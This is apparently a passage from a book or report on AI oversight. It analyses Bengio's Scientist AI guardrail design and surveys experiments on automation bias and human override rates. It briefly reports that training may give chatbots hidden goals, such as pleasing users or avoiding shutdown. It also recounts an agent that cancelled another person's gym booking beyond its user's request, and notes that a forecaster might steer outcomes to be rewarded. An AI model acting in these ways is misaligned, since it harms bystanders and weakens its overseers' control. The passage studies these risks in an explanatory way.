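Even if a chatbot separates its estimates from its advice, training may have given it goals that its developers did not choose, and those goals could affect both. Developers train large language models to imitate human writing and then to give answers that people rate highly. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, thinks both stages can produce hidden goals, such as pleasing users or avoiding shutdown.

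AI agents can also do harm while pursuing an ordinary goal. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who was fourth in line for a spot in a gym class and asked an agent if it could get him a better position. The booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation, so the agent canceled the first person's. The man had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it.

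Bengio's alternative is Scientist AI, a predictor that would estimate how likely a statement in ordinary language is to be true and would have no stake in what people do with the estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed three uses for it: helping scientists, helping researchers build more capable AI safely, and serving as a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's harmful actions. Bengio launched a Montreal nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build it, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

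*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal version, with design requirements and proofs rather than a finished system. Like Jeffrey's reply to Rudner, it separates estimating probabilities from acting on them, and it assigns each job to a different part of the system.

### Who claimed what

Much AI training text is false or meant to persuade, so Scientist AI's developers would label every record as either a fact or a claim. Direct measurements, the results of computations and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else counts as a claim, with its source and date attached. If a company announces that its product is safe, the record shows only that the company said so on that date.

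During training, the predictor also has to estimate whether each claim is true, because its truth is one possible explanation of why someone made it. If the claim that the Earth is flat appears on thousands of websites, a shared false belief explains this better than a flat Earth does. Users can then ask the predictor whether a product is safe, instead of what a person would probably say about its safety.

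Someone has to decide how well established a finding must be before it counts as a fact, which is Rudner's question about evidence. The proposed default is cautious. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) put even the claims in scientific papers in the second category. Moral statements go there too, so the training data might record that someone called torture wrong but not that torture is wrong. The 2026 paper doesn't guarantee that the predictor would arrive at moral truth, so people can't count on the predictor to tell them which harms matter.

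### Training without a stake in the outcome

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Bengio explained the danger of rewarding a forecaster whenever its forecasts come true, which is the obvious way to train one. The system could earn more reward by making the world easier to predict. For example, a system that forecasts how many hospital beds will be free might score best with forecasts that lead managers to close wards, because the number of free beds is easy to predict when a hospital is always full.

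Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. Developers train the predictor on a fixed set of past records, and they may not reward, penalize or select any version because of what its answers cause or might cause. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can use those observations only as data for a new training run. The predictor can still forecast what its own answers would do, but training never favors one result over another. A company would find this hard to follow strictly, because keeping the version that customers liked best would also mean selecting by consequences.

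Bengio and colleagues illustrate the formal condition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, partly in response to the predictor's published forecast. The two directions are mirror images, so if a predictor that meets the condition pulls the number toward 5 on one side of zero, it must pull equally toward −5 on the other. The condition does not rule out steering toward 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. How much protection the condition gives therefore depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which the paper does not analyze.

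The choice of loss function still matters. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that a classifier trained on log loss has no goal, but one trained to count one outcome twice as heavily has a preference. Doubling the weight on deterioration would distort the estimates, since the prediction that minimizes the loss for a patient with a 20 percent risk would become 33 percent. But even ordinary log loss does not treat all of an imperfect model's errors alike. The 2026 design also requires developers to devote a minimum share of training to questions about the harm they want to prevent. Their choice of harm therefore influences which estimates are most accurate, though it does not change the correct answers.

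The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to at most *C* × *R*. A predictor is dangerous if it would add more than an agreed amount of risk even with the guardrail in place. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. Nobody can calculate either number directly, so the argument depends on reasons for thinking both are small.

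One reason is that a large harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each. If each mistake had an independent 1 percent chance, the chance of all 10,000 mistakes happening would be 1 in 10^20,000. Bengio and colleagues give this figure only for a sense of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence. Real mistakes would probably not be independent, because a model that misjudges one manipulative message is likely to misjudge others like it. The theorem also does not cover uncoordinated mistakes from a lack of data, or deliberate misuse of the system.

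### How the guardrail decides

The people who deploy the system describe a harmful event, called *H*. Before releasing an answer, the software around the predictor asks it for two probabilities: *p*₁, the probability of *H* if the software releases the answer, and *p*₀, the probability if it withholds the answer. It then calculates the rise in log-odds:

ln(*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀))

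If the rise reaches a set limit, the user gets no prediction. The same test works for an agent's proposed action. A limit of ln 2, or about 0.69, blocks anything that at least doubles the odds of *H*. The table compares this limit with a simpler one that blocks any rise of one percentage point or more. In both cases the highest permitted risk is just under the figure shown.

| Risk of *H* if the answer is withheld | Highest risk if odds may not double | Extra harms per 1,000 decisions at that risk | Highest risk under the one-point limit |
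|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1 | 1.1% |
| 20% | 33% | 133 | 21% |
| 90% | 95% | 47 | 91% |

The log-odds limit treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent as equal to a rise from 20 to 33 percent, although the second adds 133 times as many harms. Someone who wants to minimize the number of people harmed would prefer a limit in percentage points. But that limit would permit an answer that raised the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in a thousand, which the log-odds limit would block. People who accept every probability in the table could reasonably prefer either measure, so choosing log-odds is a value judgment, as is choosing how high to set the limit.

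Small permitted risks can also add up. If ten answers in a row each nearly double the odds, and the effects compound, a risk of 0.1 percent grows to about 50 percent. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a second limit on the added risk from the whole deployment, which they describe as a normative choice for the designer. Lowering this limit reduces the risk tolerated but classifies more predictors as dangerous, which can weaken the theorem's guarantee. A developer would still have to show how the limit on each answer keeps the total added risk within the second limit.

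### Choosing the harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied how to bound the probability that an action violates a given safety specification, which someone else has to write. The 2026 paper similarly leaves the choice of the event *H* to the system's designers. Whether they have chosen the right event is, in the paper's words, an "important and very difficult normative question that we do not resolve here".

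The paper's example of a mental health chatbot shows how much depends on the definition of *H*, which here is severe harm to *N* users who were healthy at the start. If *N* is 100, harm to 99 people does not count. Harm to people who were already ill never counts, though they may be especially likely to use such a chatbot. The example involves many users partly because the theorem covers only harms that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. The theorem would give a hospital much less assurance about a single bad answer to one patient.

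Designers can describe *H* in ordinary words, which is an advantage because nobody has a mathematical definition of harm. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if a description has several meanings, the predictor will be less certain and the system will probably reject the request. The log-odds rule does not always work that way. Suppose *H* has two equally plausible readings:

- On the narrow reading, releasing an answer raises the risk from 0.1 to 1 percent, so the doubling limit would block it.
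- On the broad reading, the risk is 40 percent whether or not the system releases the answer.

Averaging the two readings gives a risk of 20.05 percent without the answer and 20.5 percent with it. The odds rise by only about 3 percent, so the guardrail releases an answer it would have blocked under the narrow reading alone. Designers could avoid this by testing each reading separately, but they would have to decide which readings to include.

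### When withholding an answer does harm

The guardrail compares releasing an answer with withholding it and treats withholding as the safe default. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and note that situations where withholding carries its own risk need a separate analysis. Such situations are common in hospitals, where staff can miss a case if a tool like CHARTwatch gives no alert.

Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix a vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Suppose the patch is for a hospital's records system and would raise the chance of an interruption from 0.1 to 0.3 percent while lowering the chance of a break-in from 20 to 5 percent. With these same estimates, the guardrail blocks the patch if *H* is an interruption, because the chance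 of *H* triples, but allows it if *H* is "an interruption or a break-in", because the chance of *H* falls.

A broader *H* helps only when the benefit of acting is preventing some other harm. The basic rule gives no weight to other benefits, so it applies the same limit to a useful medical answer as to a joke. Lu and Bengio propose that the system also estimate benefits, but then someone has to decide how much added risk each benefit is worth.

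### When several answers would come true

A trusted forecast can help bring about what it predicts, as with the radiotherapy model whose predictions led doctors to withhold treatment. Sometimes any of several forecasts would come true if people trusted it. Bengio's example is an election in which voters believe whatever the AI tells them.

Suppose that announcing a 90 percent chance of victory for one candidate discourages her opponent's supporters, so that her chance really becomes 90 percent. Announcing 10 percent discourages her own supporters, and her chance becomes 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues want any released probability *q* to satisfy

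*q* = P(she wins | the system announces *q*)

Both 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy the equation. Each forecast would be correct once announced, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. For other questions, there may be no value of *q* that satisfies the equation, and the software then searches for one that comes close.

The software around the predictor, rather than the predictor itself, makes this choice using "explicit, audited criteria", such as preferring the answer that makes *H* less likely. This preference is sensible if one forecast would start a bank run and another would not. In the election, though, it means that whoever defined *H* may decide who wins. For example, if *H* is the loss of a public service, the rule favors the candidate more likely to keep that service.

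The 2025 proposal offers two ways to avoid this. The system could refuse to answer when its forecast would sway an election, or it could estimate what would happen if its forecast had no influence. The second method might give a single answer, such as 50 percent, but that answer could become wrong once voters saw it.

### Putting the choices where people can see them

Scientist AI's designers aim to keep hidden goals out of the predictor, but they don't claim to remove value judgments from how it is used. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the risk threshold "is a normative choice" for society, and acknowledged that the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing" because it makes decisions. Lu and Bengio want people to define which harms are unacceptable, where to set the risk thresholds and which decisions need human approval.

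If the design works, it would make these choices much easier to examine than they are in a chatbot, whose priorities may come from hidden instructions or from its training. The definition of *H*, the limits and the rule for choosing among self-fulfilling answers would be in code outside the predictor. An auditor could read that code, and the operator could change a limit without retraining the model. This is an advantage even if the theorem's assumptions are too optimistic.

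But even if an auditor could inspect the code, its owner may be the only one who has seen it, and the design does not require a company to consult anyone about *H*. The owner could also remove the guardrail. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the earlier work on harm bounds, points out that no theorem about training can stop someone from adding software that turns the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues had raised the same possibility in 2025, noting that a user could repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carry out the answers. They concluded that technical safeguards would not be enough without laws and international treaties.

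## Automation bias in controlled experiments

Lu and Bengio want people to approve some of an AI system's actions before they take effect. Approval helps only if the person notices when the system is wrong, and psychologists have been testing how well people do this since the 1990s. Their main finding is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, despite contrary evidence.

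Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following wrong advice, as when a doctor prescribes a drug that software recommends even though the patient's chart lists an allergy to it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system did not flag, such as a patient getting worse without setting off an alert.

### The flight simulator experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds in an experiment they published in 1999. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the plane passed a marker on the map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right. Out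 of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the average results.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. The aid still improved overall performance because it helped with the 88 events it handled correctly, so comparing only the totals would hide the new errors.

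The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. But students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots can make the same mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut an engine down anyway, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

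### Why agreement alone proves nothing

Automation bias is easy to confuse with complacency, anchoring and justified reliance. Complacency is a lapse in watching a system that usually works. It can cause errors of omission, but a person can also make them by checking every gauge and discounting the readings. Anchoring is the influence of a first number on a later estimate, whether the number came from a machine or a colleague. Justified reliance means following advice because it is probably better than one's own judgment. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe the goal as appropriate reliance, which means stepping in when the output is wrong and trusting it when it is sound.

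A high rate of agreement is compatible with all of these. Suppose two reviewers each check 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 90 are right.

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Agreement | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 90 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 95% | 95 |
| Second reviewer | 85 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 95% | 85 |

Both reviewers agree with the system 95 percent of the time, but the first corrects half of its errors, while the second corrects none and adds new ones.

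Counting how often people accept wrong advice is not enough to measure automation bias, because they might have reached the same wrong answer alone. In a stronger design, researchers record a person's judgment, show the advice, and then ask for a final answer. They can then calculate how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment. They should also calculate how often correct advice fixes a wrong judgment, since the same tool can do both.

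A person who abandons a correct judgment to follow wrong advice may still be following a sensible policy. Suppose a doctor is right in 60 percent of yes-or-no cases, the software is right in 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the software is right (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 86 percent of the time. If the doctor cannot tell in which disagreements the software is wrong, she does best to follow it in all of them, although this will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. To show bias, an experiment has to give people evidence that the advice is wrong, as the gauges did in the flight simulator.

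### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

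In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to answer the question, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These figures count all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and nobody could make this mistake. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at trials with wrong advice, their model estimated rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Published rates of automation bias are therefore hard to compare without knowing which trials the researchers counted.

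The public also had less accuracy to lose by switching. In practice rounds, they identified 52 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 77 percent for cadets. Guessing would give 50 percent. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure probably overstates the problem. They count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it, and their analysis includes about as many trials as there were easier trials with AI advice in total. The 45 percent therefore seems to include people whose first answer was already right.

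In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 professionals, nearly all pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, then did so again at least two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. A common kind of DNA sequencing requires a sample with at least 25 percent tumor cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 percent as the actual percentage.

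In 67 of the 560 assessments made with AI, the pathologist's estimate moved across the threshold to match the AI's answer. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38, or about 7 percent of all assessments, replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The AI therefore did slightly more harm than good in these cases, although it brought estimates closer to the truth on average. As with loss functions, how we judge the tool depends on whether every percentage point counts or only those near the threshold.

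The 7 percent is similar to the 6 to 11 percent that Rosbach and colleagues cite from earlier medical studies, but it is uncertain. It would be higher as a share of only the cases in which the pathologist was right and the AI wrong, and lower if the researchers could subtract changes unrelated to the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumor percentages, and some would probably have changed a correct estimate to an incorrect one on a second look without any advice.

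Participants had ten seconds per image in half of the assessments. Time pressure did not change how often wrong advice overturned a correct answer, which happened in 19 of 280 assessments under time pressure and 19 of 280 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, at 28 percentage points from the truth compared with 19 points without it. That difference could be due to chance, because each group had only 19 cases and they varied widely.

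There is better evidence that people lean on the AI more when they are rushed. Researchers often measure this with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 20 percent, sees an AI estimate of 40 percent and settles on 30 percent has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. Using a similar scale from 0 to 1, Rosbach and colleagues found that average reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Averaging two independent estimates often reduces error, although Rosbach and colleagues treat moving toward the AI's estimate as anchoring. Averaging does harm when the person has reason to think the second estimate is bad. In a supplementary analysis, participants still moved toward poor AI estimates, though less than toward good ones.

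### Doctors with wrong advice

Effects can be much larger when doctors see the advice before they form a view. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a grade supposedly from an AI, and some of these grades were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
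|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The results do not show what each radiologist would have said without the suggestion, so some of the wrong grades may have come from hard cases rather than overturned judgments. By contrast, Mosier and colleagues found that more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

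Language models carry the same risk, but they give their advice in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six answers. That group scored 73 percent for diagnostic reasoning, while the other group scored 85 percent. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that the wrong answers lowered scores but not that physicians would have done better alone.

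### Advice that is unfair

Reviewers are supposed to catch discrimination as well as factual mistakes. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this with online workers who predicted whether US defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested before trial. Some saw a risk score and others did not. People who saw the score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and could not judge their own accuracy or the score's. They were also more inclined to raise their estimates in response to the score when the defendant was Black, and to lower them when the defendant was White.

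A reviewer can therefore add bias to a score even when the score treats the groups alike. *Trustworthy Human Computation* (2022) lists three standards that Green and colleagues proposed for people who use such tools: they should predict better with the tool than without it, correctly judge the tool's accuracy and their own, and respond to the tool without regard to race or gender. The workers in this experiment did not meet the last two.

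*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports a larger experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Each received recommendations from one of two AI systems, one designed to be fair and one that discriminated. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. This is strong evidence against relying on individual reviewers to filter out discrimination, because the participants worked in the relevant fields. The result may be due less to their attitudes than to the task, since someone who sees one applicant at a time has little chance of noticing that a system treats women worse on average.

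### The effort of disagreeing

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* links automation bias to people's preference for mental shortcuts. Its main example is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), a randomized experiment with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. Half of those who marked a figure as wrong also had to enter the right one.

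Workers who had to supply the right figure challenged fewer suggestions and let more errors through, as the safety report says. But they also challenged fewer correct suggestions, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68 percent versus 66 percent). After adjustment for the workers' characteristics, accuracy did not differ. The extra effort made people less willing to disagree, and whether that makes the design bad depends on how harmful missed errors are relative to challenges to correct suggestions.

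Many workplaces create the same imbalance by asking staff to justify an override but not an approval. Beck and colleagues suggest splitting the job, so that some people only judge whether an output is wrong and others correct it. Asking for a short reason for approvals as well as overrides would also make the effort more equal.

Workers who were skeptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate. Skepticism may not be the cause, because fewer than half of the workers had answered the survey about their attitudes, and the experiment could not assign attitudes at random. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because the main problem was a lack of knowledge rather than effort. Workers caught 82 percent of misspelled figures but only 31 percent of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules.

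### Do explanations help?

Seeing a system's reasons might help reviewers notice when those reasons are bad, but explanations can also make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this at Harvard Business School in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. In their experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 proposals for a global health competition. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

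Evaluators with AI were 19 percentage points more likely to make the decision the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Both AI groups made better decisions than evaluators working alone, as judged against in-depth expert assessments. But the explanations increased compliance without improving the decisions, and they may have led evaluators to reject more promising proposals. On this evidence, a well-written explanation is a poor safeguard when people have many cases to review.

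An explanation could instead warn the reviewer about the system's flaws. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people without legal training decided whether to grant parole in cases based on the COMPAS records. They made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. They agreed with the AI 58.9 percent of the time without the chart and 56.6 percent with it, which was not a significant difference.

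Daish and colleagues use this agreement rate as their measure of automation bias. Because they made the AI right in exactly half of the cases, we can also calculate from their figures how accurate participants were when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which is more informative. Without the chart, participants were right in about 68 percent of cases when the AI was right and 51 percent when it was wrong. With the chart, the figures were 66 and 53 percent. The gap narrowed from about 18 points to 13, a change too small to distinguish from chance in a group this size.

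Their main finding is that the chart made decisions fairer. The average difference between a participant's accuracy for Black and White candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided alone, 17 with AI, and 11 with AI and the chart. But participants made 8 decisions in the first condition, 16 in the second and 32 in the third, and chance produces bigger differences in smaller samples. Someone with no racial bias who was right 60 percent of the time would show average differences of about 27, 19 and 14 points in the three conditions. The researchers report a simulation in which the number of decisions made no significant difference, but this calculation suggests that the number of decisions could account for most or all of the improvement.

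### Judging first, and training

Hospitals could require a doctor to record a judgment before seeing the AI's. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterward, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a first judgment seems to make people stick to it more than it helps them recognize bad advice. It still gives the hospital the data to measure how often the advice overturns right answers and how often it corrects wrong ones.

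Having people answer before they see the advice can't remove the bias entirely. Every participant in the aircraft experiment gave a first answer, and wrong advice still led some of them to change correct answers.

A second simulator experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies at once with 144 students. Some students worked alone and others in pairs. Half saw the word "Verify" with each instruction from the aid. The students also received one of three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid against the gauges, another that they must check it, and a third that people tend to make errors of omission and commission, along with how to avoid them.

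| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| People make these two errors, and here is how to avoid them | 2.59 |

Only the third kind of training clearly reduced errors of commission, and students who received it still followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. Neither a second person nor the reminder to verify helped, and none of the remedies reduced errors of omission. These results are discouraging for hospitals and agencies that hope to make sign-off safer by adding a second signature or a warning on the screen, although students in a simulator have less at stake than hospital or agency staff.

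The West Point results look more hopeful, since cadets study AI and decision-making and followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. But Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training made the difference. The cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point, were better at the task, and took the test in 2025, three years after the public. They may also have been more motivated, because they expect to use such systems in combat.

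### When people and AI do well together

In most of the experiments that included a group without AI, the tool improved average performance, so these findings don't mean that people do worse with AI than without it. The harder test is whether a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, showed gains.

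The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. People who are good at a task seem better able to tell when to trust themselves. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, and as systems improve, more decisions will resemble the hotel review experiment, where decisions were less accurate when a person could overrule the AI.

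In breast screening, a well-designed combination of radiologists and AI can work in practice. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, with suspicious areas marked on the image.

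| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Hernström and colleagues reported the first two results in 2025, along with a 44 percent reduction in the number of readings. Gommers and colleagues reported the third in 2026. The third result is the most relevant to automation bias, because cancers that appear between screenings include those that radiologists missed. If radiologists had read less carefully whenever the software gave a low score, and nothing had made up for it, the rate of these cancers should have risen. The trial showed that the rate was not meaningfully higher with AI, but it did not show that the rate was lower. Some of the extra cancers found might never have caused harm.

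MASAI shows that radiologists and software together worked at least as well as the old arrangement, which matters more to patients than whether automation bias was absent. It does not rule out that bias. The radiologists may have missed some cancers because of a low score and found more because of a high one. They also read every mammogram themselves rather than just approving the software's output, and the software mainly determined which ones needed a second reader.

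### From the laboratory to the workplace

Many experiments use people who have no stake in the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identified five studies that reported automation bias among online workers doing tasks they knew little about, such as predicting reoffending. Three studies that gave experts a task from their own work found much weaker evidence of it, and four more with experts on suitable tasks found none. Expertise does not fully protect against automation bias, as the radiologists misled by wrong grades show, but rates from online workers probably overstate how often professionals would show it on familiar cases.

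Other features of experiments may make automation bias look less serious than it is. Researchers plant many errors to have enough to count. The grades were wrong for about a quarter of the mammograms, and the parole advice was wrong half the time. A hospital would not keep a tool that was wrong so often. With a tool that is wrong once in 200 cases, a reviewer may go weeks without seeing an error. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors from automation bias when automation is consistently accurate.

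Most experiments are also short. A doctor who has approved thousands of outputs may have learned where the tool fails, or may have stopped checking. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) therefore classifies trials by setting (laboratory or real use) and by whether they measured how the tool's effect changed with repeated use. Typical experiments also leave out the colleagues reviewers can consult at work, the queues they have to clear and the supervisors who may blame them for a bad override.

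Finally, almost all of these measures compare decisions with a correct answer. An experimenter can count how often a radiologist accepts a wrong grade, but not how often a nurse wrongly accepts a threshold, because setting a threshold requires a value judgment. A reviewer who caught every factual error would score perfectly in these experiments, but could still repeatedly approve a relative weighting of false alarms and missed cases without ever seeing it.

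## Approvals and overrides in working systems

Researchers running an experiment know which recommendations a reviewer should reject, because they planted the errors. Hospitals, courts and welfare offices rarely know this, but they can count how often staff reject a recommendation. This override rate varies widely. Clerks in Polish job centers rejected less than 1 percent of a program's results, while judges in four Utah counties rejected about 72 percent of a tool's recommendations to release a defendant without cash bail.

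### What an override rate can mean

From 2014 to 2019, the Polish program sorted unemployed people into three groups, using an interview and facts such as age and education. A person's group determined what help they could get, and people in the third group could get very little. Clerks could move someone to a different group. According to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), official figures showed that clerks did so in 0.58 percent of cases.

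Like an agreement rate, an override rate does not show how carefully people reviewed the results, because it adds together two kinds of rejection:

override rate = *eh* + (1 − *e*)*a*

Here *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong ones the reviewer rejects, and *a* is the share of right ones the reviewer rejects. The table shows four invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations to review.

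| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones rejected | Right ones rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good tool, careful reviewer | 20 | 18 | 5 | 2.3% | 7 |
| Poor tool, inattentive reviewer | 200 | 20 | 3 | 2.3% | 183 |
| Poor tool, skilled reviewer | 300 | 250 | 50 | 30% | 100 |
| Poor tool, biased reviewer | 300 | 60 | 240 | 30% | 480 |

The careful and inattentive reviewers have the same override rate, but the careful one leaves 7 wrong decisions and the inattentive one leaves 183. At a 30 percent override rate, the skilled reviewer removes two-thirds of the tool's errors, while the biased one makes 180 more wrong decisions than the tool would make alone.

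The table assumes that every case has a right answer. A judge who thinks jail is more harmful than the tool's designers thought may release someone the tool recommends detaining. She is applying a different cost ratio, and more data would not show whether she was right.

Interpreting a rate therefore requires some knowledge of how people reached their decisions. Panoptykon, the digital rights group that published the Polish report, blamed the low rate on clerks' lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and belief that the computer was objective. If that is right, the clerks were closer to the inattentive reviewer than to the careful one.

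### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible child neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. The tool gives the worker a score from 1 to 20, based mainly on the chance that a court will place a child from the household in foster care within two years. In the first version, a foster care score of 18 or more made an investigation "mandatory", although a worker could still dismiss the report with a supervisor's approval.

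For a time, a software fault gave some families the wrong score because database queries returned zeros for parts of their records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. The data covered 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including a period before the tool was in use.

Workers investigated 66 percent of the cases marked mandatory, but 57 percent of those that the fault had wrongly marked mandatory. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent when the correct score was higher and about 30 percent otherwise. More than half of the investigated families with scores that were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that range. According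 to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), investigators never see the score, so their decisions are a fairly independent check on the call workers' choices.

This doesn't prove that workers noticed the errors. They could hear the allegation and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct facts, so they may have formed their own view and given the score little weight. But they did not ignore the tool. After its introduction, they investigated 71 percent of the cases that belonged in the mandatory group, up from 58 percent, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45 percent. They also investigated most of the wrongly marked families, and below the highest scores they showed no clear ability to spot scores that were too high.

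De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that access to the original information and experience from before the tool existed both helped. They also note that the tool displayed a score without listing the facts behind it. A list might have exposed the fault, or it might have convinced workers they didn't need to check the records.

### Values in the Allegheny tool

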